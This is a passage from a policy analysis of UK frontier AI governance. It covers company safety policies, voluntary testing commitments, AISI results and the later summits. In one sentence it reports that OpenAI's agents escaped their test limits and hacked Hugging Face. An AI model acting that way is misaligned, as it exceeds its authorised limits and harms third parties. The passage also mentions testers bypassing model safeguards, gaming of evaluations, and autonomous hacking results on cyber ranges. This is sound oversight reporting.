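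The sixfold margin was less certain than it looks. A year later Anthropic reported that in one field it had not designed its tests to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe, and extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but nobody outside the company had a say in writing the rule, judging the breaches or relaxing the rule afterward.

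Anthropic credited the format partly to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the testing team at his Alignment Research Center, and to "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Companies and governments were therefore influencing each other. Christiano had joined the Taskforce's advisory board earlier that month, so someone who had helped design Anthropic's policy was advising the government that would soon recommend the format to other companies. This connection is more relevant to the summit than most of what The Citizens found out about him.

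### Promises to Washington, requests from London

Much of what Britain asked for came from Washington. In July 2023 seven companies, including the three leading labs, made eight promises to the White House. They said they would:

- let insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, which the industry calls red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
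- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- report what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society
- use AI on society's greatest challenges

The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the White House was already focusing on frontier models six weeks before Britain published its objectives for the summit.

Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, although a careful company might keep its security measures private. Wang and colleagues also criticised the White House for not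 creating a way to check whether companies kept their promises.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI answered Donelan's request on 27 October, five days before the summit. The same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good policy might contain, which covers nine processes.

| Process | Already promised or in place? | What the guide asked for |
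|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Anthropic's policy of September 2023 | Thresholds that different observers could check; warnings to governments when a model crosses one |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Promised in July | Outside testers with enough time and access to versions without safeguards |
| Reporting and information sharing | Promised in July | Details for governments before, during and after training |
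| Security | Promised in July | Protection of the surrounding systems as well as the model |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | Promised in July | A clear process for outsiders who find flaws |
| Identifying AI-generated content | Promised in July | Research on watermarks and databases of AI output |
| Research on risks | Promised in July | Work with outside researchers; tools to address the risks |
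| Preventing misuse | Not among the July promises, though some labs already did it | Filters, identity checks, plans to withdraw a model quickly |
| Control of training data | Not among the July promises | Audits of the data, including by outsiders |

The government counted six of the nine processes as repeats of promises the companies had made in July. Officials added the last two in the table, but at least one of these was not new, since Anthropic already screened users' prompts and its models' answers for harmful content. The guide's most demanding requests were in its details. For example, it called for companies to show a government, before training a model, why the training would be safe enough, which no company had promised to do.

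Responsible capability scaling, the first process on the list, most resembles a lab's own work. The UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that several firms were already putting it into action. Only Anthropic had published such a policy, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind were preparing theirs, so officials had presented one company's policy and two companies' plans as something close to an industry practice. This was agenda-setting in Wei and colleagues' broad sense.

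However, the government cannot have got the idea of a frontier summit from Anthropic's policy, which took effect 15 days after the government published the summit's objectives. In the press release, Ian Hogarth said he and his colleagues had focused on frontier AI "very deliberately", because these models were the most capable. He did not mention the companies' policies as a reason.

Officials thanked ten outside groups for their help with the guide, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND and Christiano's centre. None of the labs was among them, but officials showed the guide to the six companies before publishing it. Any comments the companies made would be the best evidence of whether they softened it, but none seem to be public. The companies may not have needed to soften it, because the government described it as "a potential menu", said it was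 not mandating anything on it, and thought the companies best placed to decide which parts applied to them.

### How the six companies scored

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the companies' answers with the guide in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. The 15 reviewers included specialists in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and security. They divided the guide into 42 practices and gave each company two points for a practice it clearly met, one for a practice it might have met and none for one it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

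| Company | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Control of training data; it seems to have thought the question was about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | No capability scaling policy of its own; it referred to OpenAI's unfinished one |
| OpenAI | 74% | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing |
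| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights and prevention of misuse |

No company had invited outsiders to examine its training data or prepared properly to withdraw a model in an emergency. None did especially well at sharing information with governments. All six met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, so the reviewers suspected that the government had worded that practice too vaguely.

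Anthropic's lead is weaker evidence of its safety than it seems. Capability scaling accounted for seven of the 42 practices, and so 14 of the 84 points. Anthropic finished about six points ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its published policy on capability scaling may explain the whole difference. It did well partly because the government had included a process much like Anthropic's own among the practices.

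The government wrote its section on misuse mainly for companies that keep their models on their own servers, where they can monitor users and cut them off. Meta let people download its models, so it could do neither. Yann LeCun could reasonably have complained that the guide treated the closed labs' way of working as normal. But a company that can't withdraw a dangerous model does have a safety problem, regardless of who wrote the guide.

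The reviewers also judged only the companies' written policies. Some observers thought the guide itself asked for too little. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called most of the requests fine but found independent risk assessments "glaringly missing", and considered no company's policy close to adequate.

### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies formally committed to the format. The UK government announced that 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral, xAI, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and the three leading labs, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the commitments to the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also repeats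 the White House promises almost item by item and uses Britain's definition of frontier AI.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risk would become "intolerable" and explain how the company had chosen them. If the company could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company chooses its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody else has to approve them.

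The companies chose very different thresholds. Suppose two firms have already released models that give real help with a biological weapon, and a third is about to release one that is equally good. The new model would exceed Anthropic's 2023 threshold, because Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks and explicitly ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse. Meta's later threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the same model might be acceptable under it.

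For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary promises were enough and when the ministry would push for compulsory ones. DSIT answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Many companies missed the deadline or did only part of what they had promised. A press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reported that most of the 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the commitment. More companies signed later, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted 20 signatories, eight of which had not honoured it. This agrees with *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, the successor to ARC Evals. Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing. IBM had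 only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices.

The three leading labs all published frameworks, and in this narrow sense they kept their word better than many of their rivals. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it was often unclear whether companies followed their frameworks, and named only Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, as having promised outside reviews. Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

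*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare 12 published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic again came first, with 34%, and the median was 18%. The two studies used different criteria and documents, but the gap between 82% and 34% suggests that the British guide was a fairly easy test. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

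The frameworks were especially weak on loss of control, one of the two main dangers the British government had chosen for Bletchley. The median score for measures against it was 6%, and the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. One would expect stronger measures if the companies had pushed for the topic because they already had solutions to sell.

### The revisions

Companies can change the safety policies they write. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions and found that in 2025 xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had promised to act if AI sped up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure and referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company also allowed itself to consider how little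 risk a model added to what competitors had already released. Neither company clearly justified its changes. Some may reflect experience, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

Anthropic made the most important change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause on its own. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said of the second, stricter list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

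Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement. Its test results were ambiguous because its models now knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It had switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. It also said that some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible without help from governments, which had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Anthropic replaced the old promise with public safety goals, which it called "nonbinding", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, in some cases with outside review.

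Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The warning in the 2023 version was much narrower, describing an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition is not such an emergency, and Anthropic had written in 2023 that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

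Karnofsky's argument has some force. A promise to stop alone does little good if a less careful company then takes the lead, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done. Anthropic also remained free to pause if it chose, as it made clear in April. But the promise to pause was what made the policy look like a rule, and the company dropped that promise before it became hard to keep. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

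Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that other companies were also retreating from their pledges. It cited a study by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies and gave the industry its worst marks for existential safety.

### From company policy to law

Critics object that the companies wrote their own rules. Defenders reply that no government had the expertise to write such rules in 2023, and that publishing the policies at least gave outsiders something to enforce.

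DSIT had almost nobody with a background in machine learning when Hogarth arrived in June. By October, however, its officials had worked with academics, think tanks and charities to produce a guide that went further than anything the companies had published. The knowledge needed for a guide, at least, existed outside the labs. A law would have been harder to write because the science of testing was so young. Officials thought it unlikely that anyone could yet define tests that would reliably detect every risk. The government could still have required companies to publish policies, allow outside testing or report incidents without settling the hardest scientific questions, but ministers preferred not to.

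The claim about enforcement is easier to test because some rules now depend on such policies. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

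The labs helped to shape these laws. Anthropic said that policies like its own had informed legislation in all three places, as it had hoped from the start. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the three laws. The laws' requirements support Anthropic's claim, although the company has an interest in taking the credit. The laws are much better evidence of the labs' influence than anything known about how the government chose the summit's subject.

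It is weaker evidence of capture, and the European and Californian rules differ in this respect. In Europe the companies supplied the format, but public authorities set criteria for its contents, so a company that leaves out an awkward subject can fail to meet them. In California a company is mainly answerable for what it has chosen to promise, and it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. It is very hard to show that a firm broke its word if it wrote only "we may pause". The law could therefore reward vague promises, although it turns specific ones into legal duties.

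Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements, so regulators may not be enforcing the policy the company is known for.

Publishing the policies allowed outsiders to notice that Google DeepMind had removed a number and that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. But nobody could stop the companies from making these changes, and only legislation could give anyone that power. Britain, which had asked for the policies, has no such law, although the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that DSIT planned a bill to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding.

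## The promise to let governments test models before release

Without a law, Britain depended on the labs' goodwill for what it most wanted from them, a chance to test their models before public release. Such testing could hurt a lab if testers found a danger that delayed a launch or published a result that embarrassed the company. The arrangement is therefore a fair test of the capture claim. If it bound the labs, the government got something substantial in return for the attention it gave them; otherwise, the labs may have gained official approval while giving up very little.

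### What the companies promised

Sunak (2023) announced the first version of the promise in *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023, before the Taskforce had a chair. He said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He named no models or dates, and the word "or" meant that a lab could have kept the promise by giving officials generous use of a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

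In TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting, the three chief executives agreed to give the government access to models before release, a firmer promise than the public wording. Officials negotiated that wording with the labs afterwards, so the labs may have persuaded the government to accept a weaker promise between 24 May and 12 June. But by the time TIME's sources spoke, testing before release had become a central part of the UK institute's work, and the sources may have remembered the promise as clearer than it was.

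A small team in Downing Street still had to work out what the promise meant in practice. According to TIME, the government asked for the model weights, which would have let its researchers examine a model's internals instead of only typing questions into it. The labs refused outright. The weights were their most valuable property, and a company that gave them to one government would find it hard to refuse the next. Officials dropped the request when they realised that a chat interface was enough for their tests, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

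They also worried that a lab's employees could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the labs would keep no logs of the tests and would not make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers would not type in anything classified. The testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can plan a difficult experiment with one can also do it with the other.

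The argument over model weights is the clearest documented case of the labs getting their way against the British government. Officials had decided that staying on good terms with the labs mattered more than pressing them, because the labs could withdraw the access that everything else depended on. However, the labs also made a concession by agreeing not to log the tests, and the government did not lose much when its request failed, since officials came to regret making it.

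The promise seemed to grow at Bletchley. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The UK government called the result a "ground-breaking plan" in its press release.

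The UK government issued the statement behind these announcements, *Safety Testing* (2023), as summit chair on 2 November. It names 10 companies and 11 governments, including the European Union but not China. They "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. The governments planned to invest in testing, share results where they safely could and develop common methods.

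| Question | Pledge of June 2023 | Bletchley statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies? | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | The same three, plus Google, Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI |
| Must they hand over models? | They give "early or priority access" | No such undertaking; they collaborate on testing |
| Before release? | "Early" suggests it, "or priority" does not require it | Tests should take place before and after release |
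| Who runs the tests? | Not specified | Developers, with governments seeing to outside tests |
| What if a test finds a danger? | Not specified | Developers are responsible for fixing it, with no duty to delay the launch |

In a little-noticed detail of the statement, the governments accepted a growing role in ensuring outside tests of models "developed within their countries". OpenAI and Anthropic develop theirs mainly in the United States, so on a strict reading the job of testing them fell to the US government. Britain could cite only a vaguer sentence that preserved the responsibilities of governments in countries where people use the models.

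Reporters at the summit could not tell whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, according to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023). Sunak was fairly open that it had no legal force. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported that he thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary one day but preferred to move quickly without laws for now. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers were telling Parliament that the companies had agreed to "the principle that states have a role in testing", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*. This is an accurate summary of the text, but much less than Sunak had announced.

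So the published arrangement did not bind the labs. They got credit for cooperating, but Sunak got at least as much, and he was the one who exaggerated the arrangement. The labs had little reason to correct him because he was praising them.

### Who refused in 2024?

In spring 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the UK institute test them first, and Anthropic had done the same with its latest models in March. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and that his company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every country. He said Meta's main relationship was with the American safety institute, a position that fits the Bletchley statement's wording about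 where companies develop their models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, soon repeated Politico's report in *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024. It said that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access Britain had asked for. But those who accused the labs of breaking their promise disagreed about which companies had made it. *Safety first?* listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, while Politico had named Meta among the companies. Sunak's list in June 2023 had included neither Microsoft nor Meta.

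Later that month the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to settle the matter. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee wanted a list of the models the institute had tested before release, a summary of the findings, and details of any changes developers had made or refused to make. It also wanted the government to name every developer that had refused access and publish the reasons.

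The committee wrote "if true" and called the Bletchley deal a "reported agreement". Its chair, Greg Clark, was less careful, and Rowe quotes him in *MPs on AI* as saying that the summit had produced "an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the institute. The Bletchley statement contains no such agreement. Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether it had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, and got no reply.

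The AI Security Institute, which took its present name in 2025, gave a brief, positive account in its *Fourth progress report* of May 2024. Hogarth wrote that there had been "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. "Engagement" could mean anything from handing over a model to holding a series of meetings. He mentioned one frontier model that his team had tested before its release, but did not name it.

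In an online discussion, one participant searched for the original promise, found the Bletchley statement and concluded that it contained no firm commitment. Another had heard from many people in AI policy, including some at the institute, that the labs had made such a commitment. A third had heard privately, from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that Politico's story was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models early. These sources supposedly could not say more because unreleased models are secret. This is second-hand evidence from unnamed people, some of whom had an interest in denying the story, but they were also in a position to know.

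The public record fits Politico's story somewhat better. By January 2025, TIME had identified three models that the institute tested before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Only Gemini Ultra came out before the dispute, so it was probably the model Hogarth had in mind. Google DeepMind would then be the only lab with a known pre-release test at the time. But TIME wrote "at least three", and a lab could have shared a model that nobody has disclosed.

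A lab that withheld a model from testing in early 2024 did not contradict the Bletchley statement, and the June pledge was too vague to break easily. Some people at the institute seem to have believed that the labs made a firmer commitment in private, but neither side has published one.

### Testing without a list

The relationship became more regular after that. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to coordinate their testing, and the two institutes later tested a version of Claude together. They found that it was better than any model they had tried before at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards. The American institute signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.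 Such memorandums record intentions and do not normally create legal duties.

The AI Security Institute now says it has pre-deployment access to leading models and "privileged access" to the way companies develop them. It had tested 16 models by January 2025 and more than 30 by that October. When an MP asked about compulsory testing, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said all this happened in "voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

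It is harder to find out which companies collaborate. In January 2026 Narayan was told in another question that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release, and was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models or access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave much the same answer in February when asked about xAI's chatbot (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026).

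Both questions concerned models the companies had already released, so secrecy makes much less sense here than it would for a model that nobody outside the company knows about. The refusal also leaves unmet the committee's 2024 demand to name the companies that say no.

This silence supports the charge that the labs won approval for little in return better than anything in the Bletchley text does. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned the institute's tests in the documents they published with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Labs can therefore advertise their cooperation and rely on ministers not to mention a refusal. The institute does not claim that the models it tests are safe, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks. But a customer who reads that a government institute tested a product may easily take this as an endorsement.

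### The results of 2026

The institute published some of its most alarming results in 2026, mainly on hacking. It tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that they have to break into without human help.

| Model and date of results | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| A newer version of Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
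| The same newer version, May | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Zero Energy | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Zero Energy | Solved in all 12 runs |

The AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute warned that its test range had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. A month later, Shah (2026) reported the improved results in *Anthropic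 Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. The institute spent five months building it with a security company and left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model's safeguards against hacking were off during the tests, so the public would not get the same help. A setup error also gave the models some extra access at the start. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". De Zoete is the former Downing Street adviser who, in Dunn's account, first arranged for the government to hear the labs' warnings.

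De Zoete's appointment will not reassure anyone who already thinks the institute is too close to the labs. The findings are some evidence against capture, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used them to tell organisations to review their defences. That is a public benefit and does not fit Wei and colleagues' definition of capture.

However, the institute largely confirmed what the companies were announcing. Anthropic had itself called Mythos too powerful for general release, and OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for hacking ability. The companies did not want to hide these results, because evidence that a model is extremely good at hacking frightens people but also shows them how capable the model is.

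Findings about weak safeguards are better evidence of independence, because they make a company look careless and an institute that existed to flatter the labs would not publish them. The joint report on Claude is one example. At a hearing in February 2026, Chi Onwurah described another to Narayan, a December 2025 report in which testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The evidence would be more convincing if a lab had objected to a finding, the institute had published it anyway and the lab had kept providing models. There may have been such cases, but outsiders cannot know, because the institute often keeps its results and the companies' responses private.

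Publishing test results also does not stop a launch. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it within days, and the results came out on 1 December. Earlier that year, in a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister confirmed that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. A peer said the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards, some of which might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models "regardless". The minister did not dispute this and said the government had given companies advice on protecting themselves.

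By then both models were unavailable worldwide because the American government had intervened. According to another peer, President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not an American citizen. The British government had tested the models in advance but, unlike the American government, had no power to delay them. The American government used its power almost at once, though a rushed order is not a good way to regulate.

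### Should the institute have legal powers?

In its May 2024 essay, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the UK's AI Safety Institute and other regulators should have legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block a release. It compared the existing arrangement to testing a new drug by standards that the manufacturer alone has set, with a regulator that cannot refuse approval. Without legal powers, it argued, a company could submit one version for testing and sell another, since small changes after a test can undo a model's safety features. It accepted that this would be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that AI companies might have to pay a levy.

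It has more recently proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Ministers have wavered on binding rules for AI. In February 2024 Sunak's government said it would consider binding requirements for the most powerful systems. Labour won the election that July after promising "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that build such models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reported that in January 2025 Labour ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on it shortly.

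A year later, the government sounded different when an MP asked what it could do to delay or ban a model that the institute thought might help people make weapons of mass destruction. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said AI should be regulated at the point of use and cited the Procurement Act 2023 as an example of existing powers. That act lets the government exclude a risky supplier from public contracts, but it would not stop the company from selling the same model to everyone else.

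Narayan defended this position on 25 February 2026 in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). When Baroness Chakrabarti put it to him that Britain required prior approval for medicines but not for AI, he replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that the institute could assess models before release while regulators enforced the law afterwards. When Onwurah asked about giving the institute a basis in law, he called its access to unreleased models "unparalleled globally" and saw no reason to change its design, though he would keep the question under review. On 3 March, Hersey (2026) wrote in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that Narayan thought the institute needed no further powers because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong.

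Narayan's argument is stronger than it may sound. The labs are mostly American, and Britain has little power over them. Friendly companies may show testers things that no statute would require them to reveal, such as how they develop their models. If access became a legal right, companies could respond by sharing only the minimum, through their lawyers. The institute also cannot yet run a test that proves a model safe, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to pass.

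Good access does not show that the institute is independent. Irving told TIME that it was hard to avoid wanting good relations with the labs in "a purely voluntary regime". An institute that relies on the labs' goodwill for access has a reason to be gentle with them, even if everyone who works there is honest. Legal powers would remove that pressure but might create another, because a lab would gain much more from capturing an institute that could block a competitor's release than from capturing the present one.

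Events in 2026 made Narayan's position harder to defend. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI. Two were the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous one.

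The government may already be closing the first of these gaps. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that ministers had added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, the government could demand, at least in law, the access that Sunak asked for as a favour in 2023.

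A dedicated AI bill looks further off. On 30 November Andy Burnham, now prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He has indicated that he wants international principles first and a British bill later, which is close to the order Sunak chose at Bletchley.

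## The later summits: Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The governments at Bletchley had agreed to meet again, and did so in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The later hosts widened the agenda a great deal, as critics had wanted Sunak to do. There is little evidence that the critics persuaded them, or that the wider agendas reduced the companies' influence.

| | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
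|---|---|---|---|
| Official title | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Hosts | South Korea and Britain | France, with India as co-host | India |
| Main text | Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the European Union | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: more than 60 countries | New Delhi declaration: more than 80 countries |
| Notable positions | China did not sign the ministers' separate statement | The United States and Britain refused to sign | The United States and China both signed |
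| Place of safety | One of three goals, and still most of the substance | At the margins, with much of it outside the venue | One theme among seven |

### Seoul

South Korea and Britain dropped "safety" from the title of the Seoul summit, only six months after Bletchley. National leaders and some company executives met by video on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as goals for governments to pursue together.

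The summit's substance changed much less than its title. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had led the Cambridge review of the companies' safety policies, discussed Bletchley's aims in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that the organisers had wanted to strengthen the science of frontier risk, give leading companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and start international cooperation on dangers that cross borders. Seoul continued all three efforts. Scientists presented an interim version of the international report on AI safety that had come out of Bletchley, and companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

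The companies' own safety policies mattered more in Seoul than at Bletchley, although Seoul's official goals were broader. The summit's title and list of goals don't show this change.

### Paris

France made the real break from Bletchley's frontier focus. Early in 2024 President Emmanuel Macron asked Anne Bouverot to prepare the next summit as his unpaid special envoy. French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* reports that she aimed to narrow the gap between countries with and without digital technology, and to encourage "AI biodiversity", presumably meaning many kinds of AI from many makers. She also said that governments had to do everything they could to mitigate the risks.

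More than 1,000 people attended the Paris summit, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), they included heads of state, business executives, NGO leaders and members of civil society, and the main themes were innovation, investment, the environment and access to AI for all.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was there and thought the organisers had "excised" risk from the programme, rather than just given it a lower priority. Groups that wanted to present new security threats or discuss company safety frameworks had to do so at short notice in hotels around the city. The organisers put the discussion of the finished international safety report in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

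He also noticed that people said little about the harms AI was already causing. This matters for the dispute over Bletchley because the signatories of the 2023 open letter had wanted Sunak to discuss those harms. In Paris, discussion of remote dangers largely disappeared, but discussion of present harms did not replace it.

A draft of the Paris summit's statement leaked on the first morning. Ó hÉigeartaigh found it vague, with no firm commitments and little mention of Bletchley's aims. According to him, The Times reported later that day that the American government had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The United States then refused to sign anyway. PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* reported that more than 60 countries signed, including China.

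Britain also refused, complaining that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security. The United States gave a less detailed explanation, and observers guessed that it disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. If Britain's explanation and the guesses about the United States are both right, Britain stayed out because the statement kept too little of Bletchley's frontier focus, while the United States had tried to remove what remained. But Britain also had an obvious interest in staying close to a new American administration, so its official reason may not have been the only one.

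### New Delhi

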